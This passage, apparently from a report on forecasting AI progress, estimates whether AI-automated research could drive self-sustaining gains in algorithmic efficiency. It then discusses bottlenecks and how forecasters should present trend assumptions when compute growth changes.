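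$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research, which they measure by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is the number of points gained for each log unit, or 2.7-fold improvement, in algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the second factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

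There is little direct evidence on that factor. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, measured productivity gains from AI were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

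Feedback below the threshold can still make a constant trend badly wrong. At 9% a point and with a fourfold productivity gain, each round of improvement leads to a further round a little over half as large. If this continued with training compute fixed, the rounds would more than double the algorithmic progress that the other research inputs would produce alone. With a twofold productivity gain, they would add about 40%.

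The 9% average may also hide a recent increase. If the first 8 of the 16 points made researchers 1.4 times as productive and the last 8 raised the total to 4 times, each of the later points would be worth about 14%, close to the threshold.

The conclusion that feedback is still too weak also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve 10-fold a year across all stages of training. If so, and if research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

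The calculation attributes all algorithmic progress to research effort. If half of that progress, in log terms, were autonomous, the return to research would be 0.5 and the threshold would double to about 31%. A forecast with an autonomous trend therefore predicts a smaller slowdown when compute growth slows and a smaller gain from automated research.

Several bottlenecks could weaken the feedback. In one experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than the returns to human labour. AI may also help with only part of the work. If two training processes each use half the compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them tenfold, total efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no compute, efficiency would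 only double. A trend fitted during a period of rapid gains would overestimate progress after the gains slowed.

Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale, so they might shrink if training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that researchers may have favoured methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were constrained, they might look for methods that work better at small scale. Past data would then exaggerate how much progress depends on compute, but nobody has yet observed the leading companies under such a constraint for long.

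### What a forecaster should report

A forecaster should show results with and without the time term, and state what happens to the term when the inputs change. The pooled vision estimates give the following gains after five years, relative to the gain at the start, assuming that human capital is flat and that past compute growth is again 0.95 log units a year.

| Treatment of the trend | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing |
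|---|---|---|---|
| Equation fitted without a trend | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold | no change |
| Trend continues regardless of compute | 2.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Trend slows in proportion to compute growth | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold | no change |

For the first row, the forecaster has to refit the equation without the trend. Deleting the trend from the longer equation would leave the compute elasticity at 0.176 instead of the refitted 0.145, and the five-year gain with continued compute growth would be 2.3-fold instead of 2.0-fold. The table also leaves out statistical uncertainty, so each row needs its own interval.

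Checking a trend against later data shows how well it predicts while conditions stay similar. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight line fitted to the best models' capabilities up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, probably because developers quickly adopted reasoning models. Such a check gives little information about a period in which compute growth slows or AI takes over much of the research.

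The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that if the present trend continues until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times as much compute. It puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, which would compound to between 32-fold and nearly 7,800-fold over five years. Anyone who extends that rate to 2030 should say whether they assume that compute keeps growing too.
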